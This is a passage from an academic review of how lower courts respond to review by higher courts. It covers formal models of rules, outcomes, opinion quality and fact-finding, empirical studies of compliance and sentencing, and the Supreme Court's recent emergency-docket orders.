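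Carrubba and Clark use *Delaware v. Prouse* (1979) as an example of a deliberate affirmance. A police officer stopped a car just to check the driver's registration, saw marijuana on the floor, seized it and arrested the driver. On their account, the Delaware Supreme Court excluded the evidence, relying on the state's constitution and taking a fairly narrow view of the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches under the federal constitution. The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed the exclusion under a rule that protected privacy more.

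*Prouse* shows that an affirmance can change the law, but not that the justices took the case for that purpose. Carrubba and Clark acknowledge that disagreement among lower courts may also lead the Court to take a case it expects to affirm, a motive their model leaves out.

The model also implies that a superior that cares more about outcomes reverses in a smaller share of the cases it reviews. The lower court responds to such a superior by making fewer doubtful admissions, so there are fewer wrong outcomes to reverse, while the number of cases the superior reviews just to change the rule stays the same.

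### From case facts to ideological distance

Carrubba and Clark test two predictions. As the courts' preferred rules move further apart, the chance of review should fall and then rise, and the chance of reversal after a review should rise and then fall. They reason that as the lower court's cut-point moves away from the superior's, it passes first through the range of doubtful admissions, then through a range with no review, and finally into the range where the superior reviews exclusions to change the rule.

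They make this argument in prose and do not prove it in their appendix. The problem is that the ranges divide case facts, not courts. A lower court with a cut-point of 2 receives both mild and intrusive searches, so its overall chance of review is an average across every row of the table.

If the two cut-points are almost the same, the superior gains almost nothing by replacing the lower court's rule or correcting its outcomes, so neither a low-cost nor a high-cost superior will review. The chance of review therefore starts at zero and must rise before the predicted fall can occur.

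In the worked example, the superior never reviews a subordinate with a cut-point of 0.5. A subordinate with a cut-point of 1.2 takes risks with its admissions, and the superior reviews about 4.1 percent of its decisions. One with a cut-point of 2 also takes risks with some exclusions, and the superior reviews 4.8 percent of its decisions. These figures would change if the courts settled on other pooling rules. Review might then fall somewhere in the middle, but Carrubba and Clark do not derive the conditions for that.

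The later part of each prediction holds up better. Between cut-points of 1.2 and 2, the chance of review rises, but the share of reviews that reverse the outcome falls from 39 to 33 percent because the superior reviews more exclusions it already agrees with.

### The test of the third model

To test their predictions, Carrubba and Clark combined a random sample of federal appeals decisions from 1925 to 1996 with every appeals decision in a second database of cases that the Supreme Court had reviewed. They kept only decisions by three-judge panels, which left 9,485 cases. The Court had reviewed 1,854 of these and reversed 921. Their estimates use 7,166 of the 9,485 cases, and they do not explain why the rest are missing.

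They measured distance with the Judicial Common Space, a set of scores that places appeals judges and Supreme Court justices on one ideological scale. The distance in each case was the gap between the middle judge on the panel and the middle justice on the Court. This distance ranged from 0 to 0.83 and averaged 0.27. They also weighted the cases to correct for the large number of reviewed ones, as Cameron and colleagues had done in their study of police searches.

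A curve that falls and then rises has a negative coefficient on distance and a positive one on distance squared, and these signs are reversed for a curve that rises and then falls. All four estimates have the predicted sign. Standard errors are in parentheses.

| | Distance | Distance squared |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of review | −1.4 (0.7) | 1.6 (1.1) |
| Chance of reversal after review | 1.9 (1.3) | −2.8 (2.1) |

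Only the first estimate reaches the usual threshold of twice its standard error. The squared term for review and both terms for reversal fall short. These estimates adjust for whether a judge on the panel dissented. Without that adjustment, the results are similar, and the same three terms fall short.

Distance and its square rise together, so the data may be better evidence about the two terms jointly than about either one separately. Carrubba and Clark do not report a joint test, but they plot the raw data, and a smooth line through it has the predicted shape for both review and reversal.

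The printed coefficients imply that the odds of review fall by about a quarter between a distance of 0 and a distance of 0.44, then rise almost to their starting level. Carrubba and Clark report that the chance of reversal rises from about 40 percent to nearly 55 percent and then drops to about 35 percent. The printed coefficients give a flatter curve, from 45 to 53 to 37 percent. The intercept for review also doesn't match the review rates in Carrubba and Clark's text, although this mismatch affects the height of the curve more than its shape.

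If both curves are real, they are evidence against the benchmark model, in which the lower court ignores review and both review and reversal only become more likely with distance. But the initial fall in review is the best-supported part of the result, and the third model does not imply it. That fall is also hard to reconcile with Black and Owens's finding that the justices were less likely to review an unwelcome decision from ideological allies than from opponents.

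The estimates do not control for the year, so changes over time could have produced some of the pattern. The number of appeals grew enormously, which reduced the chance that the Court would review any one of them. If the two levels of court were also closer together in some decades than in others, the estimated effect of distance would partly reflect the date. Carrubba and Clark tried to control for differences between circuits and got nearly identical coefficients, but they could not calculate standard errors for those coefficients.

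The test also does not measure the rules that the lower courts wrote, because Carrubba and Clark had no easy way to locate them. It therefore provides some evidence about when the Supreme Court reviews and reverses, but not about whether lower courts trade rules for outcomes as the model describes.

### Whether judges comply more when review is likely

Klein and Hume tested whether fear of reversal explains most compliance. They reasoned that if it does, judges should comply more often in cases that the Supreme Court is more likely to take. They drew 15 search cases per year from 1961 through 1990 and could use 440 of the 450.

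For each case, they estimated the chance that the Court would review a decision it disliked, using factors the judges could know in advance. Review was more likely if the trial judge had published an opinion, if all the active judges of the circuit heard the appeal together, or if the circuits disagreed about the law. It was less likely when the courts of appeals had more cases.

If anything, compliance fell as the chance of review rose, with an estimated coefficient of −1.26 and a standard error of 0.65. An increase in the chance of review from 10 to 50 percent was associated with a drop of about 6 percentage points in the chance of a compliant outcome. The judges reached the expected outcome in 50 of the 52 cases where the chance of review was 10 percent or less, and in five of the nine cases where it was above 80 percent.

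The difficulty of the cases might explain part of this. The justices tend to take disputes in which the law is unsettled, so a lower court that wants to obey may not know how they would rule. Important cases may also tempt judges to pursue their own policies. Klein and Hume controlled for how predictable the Supreme Court's decision was, and the result remained.

Klein and Hume's evidence on caseloads is harder to explain away. The courts of appeals decided 2,681 cases in 1961 and 19,322 in 1990, so judges must have known that any one decision had become much less likely to attract the Supreme Court's attention. Yet Klein and Hume estimate that judges in 1990 were only about 2 percent less likely to comply in an average case, and that difference could be due to chance.

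One result does fit the idea that circuits comply because they fear reversal. Circuits that the Court had recently reversed unusually often were more likely to comply. The difference was small, about 4 percentage points between circuits at the 20th and 80th percentiles for recent reversals.

Klein and Hume's test is strong evidence against fear as the main reason for compliant outcomes in these cases. It is less informative about rules because, as they note, a judge can often rule as she likes on one legal issue and use another to reach the outcome the Supreme Court would want. This is close to the trade in Carrubba and Clark's model, and a study of outcomes would miss it.

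The result is still a problem for that model, under which a greater threat of review should improve outcomes as well as rules. If the known cost of review in the earlier worked example falls from 1 to 0.8, the range for the pooling rule drops from 0.5–0.85 to about 0.22–0.73, and the lower court wrongly admits evidence in fewer cases.

But fear may not always raise compliance. In a count of outcomes, the pandering in Hirsch and colleagues' model would offset some of the extra compliance by more liberal courts.

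Fear of reversal may also matter more in other courts and other kinds of dispute. Klein and Hume suggest that trial judges might take reversal more seriously because higher courts review their decisions more often. Smith (2014), in *Law, Fact, and the Threat of Reversal From Above*, argues that appeals judges have more freedom when a dispute depends on its particular facts, because the Supreme Court is less likely to review it than a dispute about the law. If so, a study that mixes the two kinds of dispute could understate the effect of review in disputes about the law.

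### Whether judges follow the old Court or the current one

A judge who feels bound by precedent and one who tries to please the current Supreme Court justices will usually make the same decisions. Their decisions may differ when new justices dislike an old precedent. In 1999, for example, a panel of the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit declined to follow *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966), which requires police to warn suspects of their rights before questioning them. The panel may have been anticipating the views of a Supreme Court that had become much more conservative since 1966. But the panel was conservative too, so it may have been following its own preferences. The Supreme Court reversed the panel's decision in 2000, so if the panel was trying to predict the justices' views, it was wrong.

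One such case cannot separate the explanations, but many cases can, because panels differ in ideology while facing the same Supreme Court. *Strategic Defiance and Compliance in the U.S. Courts of Appeals* (Westerland, Segal and colleagues, 2010) examines how the courts of appeals treated a random sample of 500 Supreme Court decisions from the 1953 to 1990 terms. It follows their treatment up to 2000 using Shepard's Citations, a service that classifies how later opinions treat earlier ones.

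The study covers 10,198 treatments of precedent. About half followed the precedent, 21 percent were neutral and 29 percent departed from it in some way. The study also estimates how three ideological distances affected the treatment. A negative coefficient means that treatment is less favourable when the distance is greater.

| Distance between | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| The current Supreme Court and the Court that set the precedent | −0.635 | 0.141 |
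| The appeals panel and the Court that set the precedent | −0.069 | 0.099 |
| The appeals panel and the current Supreme Court | 0.013 | 0.125 |

When the current Court was ideologically close to the Court that set a precedent, a panel had a 54 percent chance of following the precedent and about a 25 percent chance of departing from it. When the two Courts were very far apart, the chances were 41 and 37 percent. The panel's own ideology had no detectable effect, and the standard errors are small enough that an effect as large as the current Court's is unlikely.

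This is good evidence against the idea that judges follow precedents mainly because they agree with them. It also counts against the idea that they feel bound to apply each precedent exactly as the original justices left it, since a precedent keeps its legal force when those justices retire. Judges seem to respond to the current Court, but they could do so because they fear reversal or because they believe a lower court ought to decide as its superior would. Both motives predict the same response to a change in the Court's membership.

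Klein and Hume's results make fear the less likely of the two explanations. But the studies are not directly comparable, because Klein and Hume examined outcomes in search cases, while the other study covers treatments of precedent across many areas of law. Klein and Hume also found that judges' ideology strongly affected outcomes. A panel could perhaps treat a precedent respectfully and still reach its preferred outcome by reading the facts to favor it.

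Panels were more likely to follow a precedent that their own circuit had already treated favourably. The chance was 43 percent with no earlier favourable treatments and 64 percent with ten. If lower courts cared only about the current justices, their circuit's past decisions should have made little difference. Westerland and colleagues suggest that judges are often unsure how a precedent applies to new facts and learn from one another. A duty to follow the circuit's own precedents would produce the same pattern, as would some lasting feature of a precedent that makes it fit one circuit's cases better than another's.

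### When a new precedent arrives by chance

Klein and Hume could not see how to identify what does make judges comply. One approach is to find precedents that change for reasons unrelated to the lower judge or the case in front of her. Chen and Frankenreiter (2022) did this in *Judicial Compliance in District Courts* with trial judges in the federal district courts, whose superiors are the courts of appeals.

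Chen and Frankenreiter studied attempts to "pierce the corporate veil", which means making a company's shareholders pay its debts. The law on this is vague and leaves judges a lot of discretion. The study included only cases filed before an appeals decision and ended after it, so that the new precedent could not affect which disputes reached court.

The courts of appeals assign judges to cases at random, and some judges are more willing than others to make shareholders pay. Whether a new precedent favours creditors therefore depends partly on chance. Researchers can use only this chance variation to separate the effect of the precedent from economic or political trends that might influence both levels of court.

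Chen and Frankenreiter found that district judges were 29 to 37 percentage points more likely to rule in the same direction as the higher court after an appeals decision that came from the same area of law and settled the merits of the claim. In the raw data from a 2016 version of the paper, by Chen, Frankenreiter and Yeh, 17 of 20 district court judgments went at least partly to the plaintiff after an appeals decision in favour of piercing the veil. About 62 percent of the other 58 judgments did.

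Most of the appeals decisions approved or rejected the legal test's application to a particular set of facts, without changing the test's wording. The district judges therefore seem to have treated an outcome as information about which facts their superior thinks satisfy the test.

This is strong evidence that shared preferences are not the whole explanation, because a district judge's own views do not change when a random draw puts different judges on an appeals panel. But the sample is small, with only 78 of the 425 cases in the 2016 version ending in a judgment. The simplest estimate, 29 points, was right at the usual 5 percent threshold for significance. The 37-point estimate, which uses the random assignment, was statistically stronger.

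The evidence against fear of reversal as the motive for compliance is weaker. Chen and Frankenreiter report that reversals had no significant effect, and the 2016 version presents this as a sign that judges were not mainly trying to avoid them. But a district judge who fears reversal should care about what the higher court will do next, and she learns this from affirmances as well as reversals. With so few judgments, the study could also have missed a moderate effect.

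### Measuring the rules themselves

These studies record outcomes, reviews or how one opinion treats another, but none places a lower court's rule on a scale. Even the labels that Westerland and colleagues used are ambiguous. In most of the departures they counted, a court "distinguished" a precedent, meaning that it held the precedent did not apply to the facts. A judge may do this to evade the precedent or because the facts really are different.

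Researchers can measure some features of opinions from their text. Smith used computer-assisted analysis to estimate how far a dispute depended on facts or on law. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) identifies the kinds of argument in decisions by the two highest Czech courts, and reports that the decisions rarely relied on the wording of statutes. But two opinions can use the same kinds of argument and still permit different searches. To test Carrubba and Clark's model, a researcher would need to know which searches each opinion permits.

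With such a measure, a researcher could compare the rules that the same judges write in mild and severe cases without putting rules and ideology on the same scale. Judges who ignore review should state the same rule whatever the facts, and judges who feel bound by the superior's rule should state that rule. Judges who trade rules for outcomes should write more lenient rules when a very intrusive search leads them to exclude the evidence.

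Even this comparison could mislead. A cautious judge who excludes drugs found in a ransacked house may hold only that a search this bad is unlawful, and leave milder searches undecided. Her rule would look lenient, like the rule of a judge who was using the severe facts to change the law.

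## Why written reasons can mislead too

A superior that reads opinions can catch a subordinate stating the wrong rule, an error it would miss if it only counted outcomes. But the subordinate writes the opinion, so it decides how much work to put into the argument, how to describe the facts and which legal ground to rely on. It can use each of these choices to get the result it prefers.

### Better opinions for more distant rules

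Clark and Carrubba (2012) add opinion quality to their model of rules and outcomes in a companion paper, *A Theory of Opinion Writing in a Political Hierarchy*. Quality can mean how reliably an opinion leads to the intended results in later cases, how well its reasoning fits existing law, or how clearly the court expresses it. The superior values quality, and the subordinate has to work to produce it.

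The superior's cut-point is again 0 and the subordinate's is L, which is above 0. The subordinate chooses a rule, r, and a level of quality, q. If the superior leaves the decision alone, the payoffs are

superior: −r² + q, plus φ if the outcome is right by its own rule

subordinate: −(L − r)² − c(q), plus φ if the outcome is right by its own rule.

Here c(q) is the cost of effort, and this cost rises faster as quality improves. A quality of 0 is the level the subordinate would choose if it had no superior to satisfy.

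A review costs k and works as in the earlier model, except that the superior also writes an opinion of quality Q. With b again the probability that the subordinate's outcome was already right, the superior reviews when

r² + (1 − b)φ + (Q − q) > k.

Only the last term on the left is new. Each extra unit of quality offsets a one-unit increase in r², so better writing lets the subordinate adopt a more distant rule.

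For example, suppose k = 1 and Q = 1, and the search was so intrusive that every court would exclude the evidence. Then b = 1, and the superior accepts any rule up to √q. With a baseline opinion, the subordinate can safely state only the superior's own rule, but with an opinion of quality 1 it can state a rule of 1. Its best choice satisfies

r = L/(1 + c′(q)),

where c′(q) is the cost of a little more quality. Suppose that quality costs an ordinary judge q²/2 and a skilled judge half as much.

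| Judge | Own cut-point, L | Rule stated | Quality of opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Ordinary | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Skilled | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Skilled | 2 | 1.18 | 1.39 |

The ordinary judge with a cut-point of 2 and the skilled judge with a cut-point of 1.5 write identical opinions. The ordinary judge makes up for her lack of skill by working harder, because she has more to gain from moving the rule. Clark and Carrubba therefore call skill and extreme preferences observationally equivalent. An opinion that both types would write doesn't change the relative odds of the two types, so their claim that a judge who consistently writes good opinions is "just as likely" to be extreme as to be able holds only if the two were equally likely beforehand.

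A judge's record on review can mislead in the same way. Suppose the superior's own opinion would have quality 2 instead of 1. An ordinary judge with a cut-point of 1 then does best to write a baseline opinion and let the superior review it, because an opinion good enough to escape review would take more effort than it is worth to her. An ordinary judge with a cut-point of 1.5 does better to make that effort and escape review. The judge who disagrees more with the superior therefore ends up with the better opinion and the cleaner record. Clark and Carrubba point out that supporters of judicial nominees often cite both the quality of a nominee's opinions and her record on review.

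The model also removes a possible test for whether a subordinate anticipates review. In Carrubba and Clark's earlier model, such a subordinate's rules level off as its preferences get further from the principal's. But when the subordinate can use higher quality to make up for a rule the principal likes less, its rules keep shifting as its preferences do. In the example, an ordinary judge with a cut-point of 3 would state a rule of 1.21.

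The superior can read the rule, so it is not deceived about it. It accepts the rule because the quality compensates for it, and all four opinions in the table leave it exactly as well off as a review would. The people likely to be misled are those who use opinions to decide which judges to promote or trust.

Telling the two judges apart would require knowing how much effort each opinion took, since the ordinary judge's takes twice as much as the skilled judge's. That would mean tracking drafts and working hours, including those of law clerks. Comparing cases of different importance would also help in principle. If the cost of review were 1.5 instead of 1, the ordinary judge would state a rule of 1.13 and the skilled judge one of 1.10, but nobody can measure legal rules finely enough to detect that difference.

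### Finding facts that fit the rule

Clark and Carrubba assume, as in their earlier model, that judges cannot misreport the facts. In *Judicial Fact Discretion* (2008), Gennaioli and Shleifer drop this assumption for trial judges, who decide which witnesses to believe. US appeals courts normally accept a trial judge's factual findings unless they are clearly wrong.

Suppose the superior's cut-point is 4, a trial judge's is 6, and a search has intrusiveness 5. The judge believes the police officer on every disputed point, finds that the search's intrusiveness was only 3.9, states the superior's rule and admits the evidence. She states the right rule and her outcome follows from the facts she gives, but those facts are wrong.

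Gennaioli and Shleifer analyse this with a company whose explosives injure someone. The law requires the company to pay damages equal to the harm. The true harm is h, and the judge finds a harm of h′ and awards that amount. Her loss is

(h′ − d)²/2 + c(h′ − h)²/2,

where d is the award she would like to make and c measures how hard it is to bend the facts. She minimises this loss by finding

h′ = (d + ch)/(1 + c),

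a compromise between the award she wants and the truth.

Suppose the true harm is $50,000, the maximum possible harm is $100,000, and c = 1. A judge who wants to award the maximum finds harm of $75,000, one who wants to award nothing finds $25,000, and an unbiased judge finds $50,000. All three state the same rule and follow it exactly. If c rises to 3, the biased judges' findings move closer to the truth, to $62,500 and $37,500.

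An appeals court that accepts the facts as the judge reports them has to affirm all three awards. It would reverse a judge who reported harm of $50,000 and awarded $75,000, but a judge who can adjust the facts has no reason to report ones that don't support the award. A judge could therefore shade the facts by any amount and never be reversed.

Even a superior that discovered that a judge had shaded the facts might not learn why, because an unbiased judge may do so to avoid being reversed by biased ones. Suppose earlier cases have settled only what to award when there is no harm or the maximum harm. For any harm in between, a quarter of appeals courts would always award nothing, a quarter would always award the maximum, and the rest are unbiased. If an unbiased trial judge truthfully finds harm of $40,000 and awards that amount, half of the appeals courts would reverse her. If she dislikes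 reversal enough, she will find no harm and award nothing, because no appeals court can reverse that decision.

Gennaioli and Shleifer illustrate the problem with *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), in which a woman sued a five-year-old boy after falling where a chair had been. The trial judge accepted the boy's account that he had moved the chair to sit on it himself, then noticed she was about to sit down and tried to push it back. The judge ruled for the boy because he had not meant to hurt her. The appeals court held that the boy could be liable if he had known she was about to sit there, and sent the case back. The judge reviewed the evidence and now found that the boy had known this when he moved the chair.

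The two findings conflict, and each made it easy to apply the law as the judge then understood it. Gennaioli and Shleifer suggest that he may have disliked a lawsuit against a small child, or may have wanted to avoid reversal both times. They also acknowledge a possible innocent explanation. The appeals court had asked him to look specifically at what the boy knew, and doing so may have changed the judge's mind.

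To detect shading in a single case, the superior would have to re-examine the evidence. A transcript records what the witnesses said but not how they said it, so a thorough check could mean repeating much of the trial, which is the work the superior had delegated. Gennaioli and Shleifer add that if appeals judges are as biased as trial judges, letting them find the facts only recreates the problem on appeal. The remedies they mention include rules that depend on a few facts that are easy to verify.

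Comparing judges takes less work. If a court assigns cases at random, its judges should find similar facts on average. In the explosives example with c = 1, and with harm spread evenly from zero to the maximum, one biased judge's findings would average $75,000 and the other's $25,000. The comparison shows that the judges differ but not which of them is wrong, and it can't detect any shading that all the judges share.

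### Evidence from criminal sentencing

Stories of judges shading the facts are common, but Kastellec notes that empirical studies are rarer. One such study, *Strategic Judging Under the U.S. Sentencing Guidelines* (Schanzenbach and Tiller 2007), compares sentences in the federal district courts. The numbers here come from a 2005 version of the paper, which reaches the same overall conclusions.

The Sentencing Guidelines, introduced in 1987, gave judges a grid that set a range of prison terms based on the defendant's criminal history and the offence level, a number representing the seriousness of the offence. The crime of conviction set a base level, which the judge adjusted for the facts of the case, for example by taking off two levels for a "minor" participant and four for a "minimal" one. Each level changed the minimum sentence by roughly 10 to 15 percent. Judges adjusted the level in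 91 percent of cases, and appeals courts gave them a lot of freedom to do so.

Schanzenbach and Tiller used 365,062 criminal sentences from 1992 to 2001. The data did not name the judges, so they looked at how the share of each district's judges appointed by Democratic presidents changed over time. They used these changes to estimate how sentences would differ between a district with only Democratic appointees and one with only Republican appointees. They expected Democratic appointees to be more lenient on violent, theft and drug crimes.

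The table gives the estimated difference in months. A negative number means shorter sentences from Democratic appointees, and standard errors are in parentheses.

| Crime | Comparing cases with the same final offence level | Comparing cases with the same base offence level |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | +1.7 (3.3) | −7.1 (3.5) |
| Theft | −3.6 (4.4) | −7.6 (5.5) |
| Violence | −6.4 (3.9) | −8.9 (4.3) |

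The middle column compares defendants whose offences were equally serious by the judge's own findings. In drug cases, the party gap disappears, so someone who checked each sentence against the facts in the judge's ruling would conclude that the two groups of judges sentence alike. The last column compares defendants before the judge made any adjustments, and shows a gap of about seven months.

The evidence is weaker for violent crimes, where most of the gap remains in both columns. Across the three types of crime, Democratic appointees gave sentences about seven months shorter, or 10 percent of the average sentence, when the base level was the same. They also set final offence levels about half a level lower, with a standard error of about a quarter of a level.

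In drug cases, even the base level depends partly on the judge, who decides the quantity of drugs involved. When Schanzenbach and Tiller stopped holding the base level fixed, the gap in drug sentences grew to 15 months. Some of that increase could reflect real differences in drug quantity.

None of this proves that any judge misdescribed the facts. The line between a minor and a minimal participant is vague, so two honest judges could draw it in different places. The comparison also can't show whether Democratic appointees were too lenient or Republican appointees too harsh. More than 90 percent of the sentences followed plea bargains, so some of the difference may come from prosecutors and defendants who agreed on facts they expected the local judges to accept.

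In the 2005 figures, the difference in offence levels between Democratic and Republican appointees was almost the same whichever party's appointees held the majority on the appeals court. The figures therefore do not show that judges distort facts especially when they disagree with the appeals court above them, although Gennaioli and Shleifer cite the study as evidence of this.

However, adjusting the facts did not give judges complete freedom. *Racial Disparities, Judge Characteristics, and Standards of Review in Sentencing* (Schanzenbach 2015) found that Democratic appointees were more lenient than Republican appointees when the Guidelines were less binding. If judges could have reached any sentence they liked by adjusting the facts, it would not have mattered how binding the Guidelines were.

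### Choosing the ground that is hardest to review

A judge can often justify the same result in more than one way. Suppose an appeals court wants to strike down an environmental regulation. It can hold that the statute does not allow the regulation, which a higher court can check by interpreting the statute. Or it can hold that the agency did not justify its decision properly, which a higher court can check only by working through the agency's reasoning and evidence.

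Tiller and Spiller (1999), in *Strategic Instruments*, argue that decision makers who expect opposition from above will sometimes base a decision on the ground that takes more work to review, even if it also means more work for themselves. They analyse an agency reviewed by a court, then a lower court reviewed by a higher one.

Suppose the superior wants to keep a policy at 0 and the subordinate wants to move it to 10. Each loses one unit for every unit of distance from the policy it wants. The superior can accept the new policy or take a loss to restore the old one.

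| | Simple ground | Complicated ground |
|---|---|---|
| Subordinate's cost of using it | 1.5 | 2 |
| Superior's cost of reversing it | 1 | 4 |
| Furthest policy the superior accepts | 1 | 4 |
| Subordinate's net gain | −0.5 | 2 |

Without review, the subordinate would use the simple ground and move the policy to 10, but with review it uses the complicated ground and moves the policy to 4. The reasons it gives may be sound, but it chose them because they take a lot of work to check.

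Smith and Tiller (2002), in *The Strategy of Judging*, tested whether judges are more likely to choose hard-to-reverse grounds when a decision moves policy towards what they want. Schanzenbach and Tiller report that the test used appeals court decisions reviewing the Environmental Protection Agency and supported the theory.

The same pattern could arise without judges acting strategically. Judges are most likely to rule against their own preferences when a statute leaves them no choice, and they would naturally cite it. When the statute is unclear, a judge who dislikes a regulation may sincerely find the agency's reasoning unconvincing. Schanzenbach and Tiller also note that the earlier study assumed the political relationship between the lower and higher courts instead of measuring it.

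The sentencing data do include a measure of that relationship. A judge could adjust the offence level, or could depart from the Guidelines' range altogether by ruling that the case had unusual features the Guidelines did not cover. That ruling was partly a legal one, and appeals courts reviewed it more strictly than findings of fact. If judges choose their grounds with review in mind, they should depart more freely when the appeals court shares their views.

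Schanzenbach and Tiller found some support for this in violent, theft and drug cases. They left out departures that prosecutors had requested in return for a defendant's help. The part of the party gap that came from departures was about 6.6 months larger under appeals courts with a Democratic majority than under those with a Republican one (standard error 2.9).

The theory also predicts that the appeals court's politics will matter much less for factual adjustments. Its politics made almost no difference to adjustments measured in offence levels. But in cases without departures, where the gap should come mainly from adjustments, it was still about 5.3 months wider under Democratic appeals courts. The standard error was 3.6, so the effect may not be real, but the estimate is also too close to 6.6 to show that judges treated adjustments and departures differently.

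To detect a strategic choice of grounds, a superior would have to know which other grounds were available and whether the judge would have used the same ground to reach a result the judge disliked. The superior can easily find many of the available grounds in the parties' written arguments. To learn what the judge would have done otherwise, the superior needs many comparable cases. Checking whether the stated ground is correct in a particular case requires a laborious review, and the judge was counting on that difficulty.

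### How much reading the rule adds

Reading the stated rule can still reduce disobedience, even when the subordinate misdescribes the facts. In the earlier example, with searches spread evenly from 0 to 10 and cut-points of 4 and 6, a subordinate that applies its own rule decides 20 cases in 100 wrongly. If the superior reads every opinion and reverses any that states a different rule, the subordinate has to state a cut-point of 4 and describe the facts to fit it. If it can misdescribe a search by at most one point without getting caught, it can wrongly admit evidence only from searches between 4 and 5. Wrong outcomes fall from 20 to 10 in 100, although every opinion looks compliant.

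The stated rule also protects later cases. Other judges will follow the cut-point of 4, whereas a false finding about one search has little effect on anyone else. Shading the facts can therefore make one outcome wrong but leaves the rule intact, unlike the trade in Carrubba and Clark's model, where the outcome can be right while the rule is wrong. A superior that cares mainly about future cases gains a lot by reading rules. One that cares about the people in each case gains less, because it still has to check the facts independently, at least in a random sample.

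The benefit also depends on whether the stated rule actually limits the subordinate. Tiller and Spiller give the example of the National Labor Relations Board, which decided when employers could stop recognising a union. The Board said it weighed all the circumstances to decide whether an employer had acted in good faith, but a 1995 study by Flynn found that it nearly always ruled against the employer. Someone who read only the stated test would have thought that employers had a reasonable chance of winning, and would have needed to count the outcomes to discover that they did not.

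## When the superior's own rule is vague or unstated

An observer can't tell whether a decision was disobedient without knowing what obedience required. In the earlier search examples, the superior's cut-point was 4 and the subordinate knew it. If the superior still has 4 in mind but tells its subordinates only to exclude evidence from "unreasonable" searches, a loyal subordinate could honestly place the line anywhere from 3 to 7. Now the subordinate admits evidence from a search of intrusiveness 5. A disloyal subordinate with a cut-point of 6 would always do this, but a loyal one would do it half the time. A superior that initially thought the two types equally likely can therefore raise its probability of disloyalty only to 67 percent. If it had announced a limit of 4, the same decision would have been almost conclusive evidence of disloyalty.

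A precise rule also makes it harder to defy the superior quietly. *Rebellious Judges* (Mariner, 2003) describes an Alabama judge who refused to strike down a school prayer law in 1983. To justify the decision, the judge had to write that the Supreme Court "has erred in its reading of history." With a vaguer precedent, the judge could have upheld the law while claiming to follow the Court.

### Why a court might choose to be vague

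Research had already shown that officials are less likely to carry out vague judicial opinions than clear ones. In *The Value of Vagueness*, Staton and Vanberg (2008) offer two main reasons why judges write vague opinions anyway. They study courts' dealings with legislatures and other policy makers, not with lower courts.

One reason a court may issue a vague order is that it does not know how to achieve the result it wants. If it finds a prison unlawfully overcrowded, officials may know better than the judges whether to build more space, transfer prisoners or release some early. A vague order lets officials use that knowledge, but it also lets them pursue their own aims. It therefore suits a court that is unsure about the means and trusts the officials.

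The other reason is that vagueness can hide defiance. Courts depend on other people to carry out their orders, and open defiance makes courts look weak. If officials are likely to resist, a vague order makes their resistance harder for the public to detect. But officials who ignore a clear order risk public anger, and a vague order removes that pressure to comply. Suppose a court gains 1 if officials obey a clear order, loses 1 if they openly defy it, and gains 0.2 from partial compliance with a vague order. It should write a clear order only if it thinks the chance that officials will obey is above 60 percent.

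The Supreme Court's 1955 order to desegregate public schools "with all deliberate speed" fits both reasons, since local conditions varied and many officials were hostile. A school district that needed time to redraw its attendance zones and one that intended to do nothing could both claim to be complying. If a court sees no open defiance, officials may be obeying, or the court may have expected defiance and written a vague order to avoid exposing it.

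### Precise rules and flexible standards

Lax's 2012 model deals with the same choice in a judicial hierarchy, where the higher court can easily observe only one of two relevant facts. The higher court can impose a bright-line rule based on that fact, or a flexible standard that requires the lower court to weigh both. The rule makes disobedience easy to see, but it ignores the other fact, so it gives some wrong results even when the lower court follows it.

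For example, suppose judges score each search from 0 to 10 on how private the place was, which the superior can see, and from 0 to 10 on how weak the officers' grounds were, which it can't. All combinations are equally likely, and the superior wants the evidence excluded when the total is 10 or more. It could announce a rule that excludes evidence whenever the visible score is 5 or more. It would see every breach, so assume all judges obey. Alternatively, it could announce its real standard, a total of 10 or more, and leave judges to apply it unchecked.

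| Total at which the subordinate wants to exclude | Wrong outcomes under the rule | Wrong outcomes under the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (same as the superior) | 25% | 0% |
| 12 | 25% | 18% |
| 14 | 25% | 32% |

The superior does better with the standard until the subordinate's preferred total reaches about 12.9. Occasional audits of the hidden fact would raise that threshold. A superior may therefore choose a precise rule because it distrusts its subordinates, even though it thinks the rule is a poor guide to individual cases.

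The rule makes breaches visible, but it also hides what the subordinates want, because all three in the table make identical decisions under it. The rule can also conflict with the superior's own preferences. A search that scores 6 for privacy and 1 for weak grounds totals only 7, so the superior would want the evidence admitted, but its rule requires exclusion. A subordinate that admits the evidence gives the superior the outcome it prefers, but looks defiant because it breaks the rule.

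### Orders with few reasons

Subordinates have even less to follow when a superior announces only an outcome than when it sets a loose standard. The US Supreme Court has often announced only outcomes since January 2025, when President Trump began a second term and trial courts started blocking many of his administration's policies. The administration repeatedly asked the Court for stays, which suspend a lower court's ruling while an appeal continues. The Court handles these requests on its emergency docket, usually with limited briefing and no oral argument.

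*Interim Orders, the Presidency, and Judicial Supremacy*, a Harvard Law Review essay on 18 such orders from the first seven months of the presidential term, argues that they can strongly affect how lower courts decide other cases, although they typically contain little reasoning. The ABA Journal's *Most federal judges responding to survey express dissatisfaction with SCOTUS emergency docket* cites a New York Times finding that at least seven of about 20 orders on the administration's policies gave no reasons. In the Court term that ended in October 2025, the Court for the first time decided more cases on its emergency docket than after oral argument, according to a ProPublica analysis that Techdirt republished in July 2026.

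Even the outcome can be unclear. In *249. The Language of Supreme Court Stays*, Vladeck (2026) describes a September 2026 stay in a dispute over Missouri's election map. The Court used standard wording, but many people following the case misunderstood which ruling it had suspended.

In *Trump v. Boyle* (2025), the Supreme Court explained what it expects of lower courts. Two months earlier, in *Trump v. Wilcox*, it had let the president remove members of two independent agencies while their lawsuits continued. That order did not overrule *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that let Congress protect such officials from dismissal. A Maryland trial judge then ruled in favour of dismissed members of a third agency, the Consumer Product Safety Commission. The Court stayed that ruling and wrote that *Wilcox* "squarely controlled" the case. It added that its interim orders do not settle the law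 but do "inform how a court should exercise its equitable discretion in like cases."

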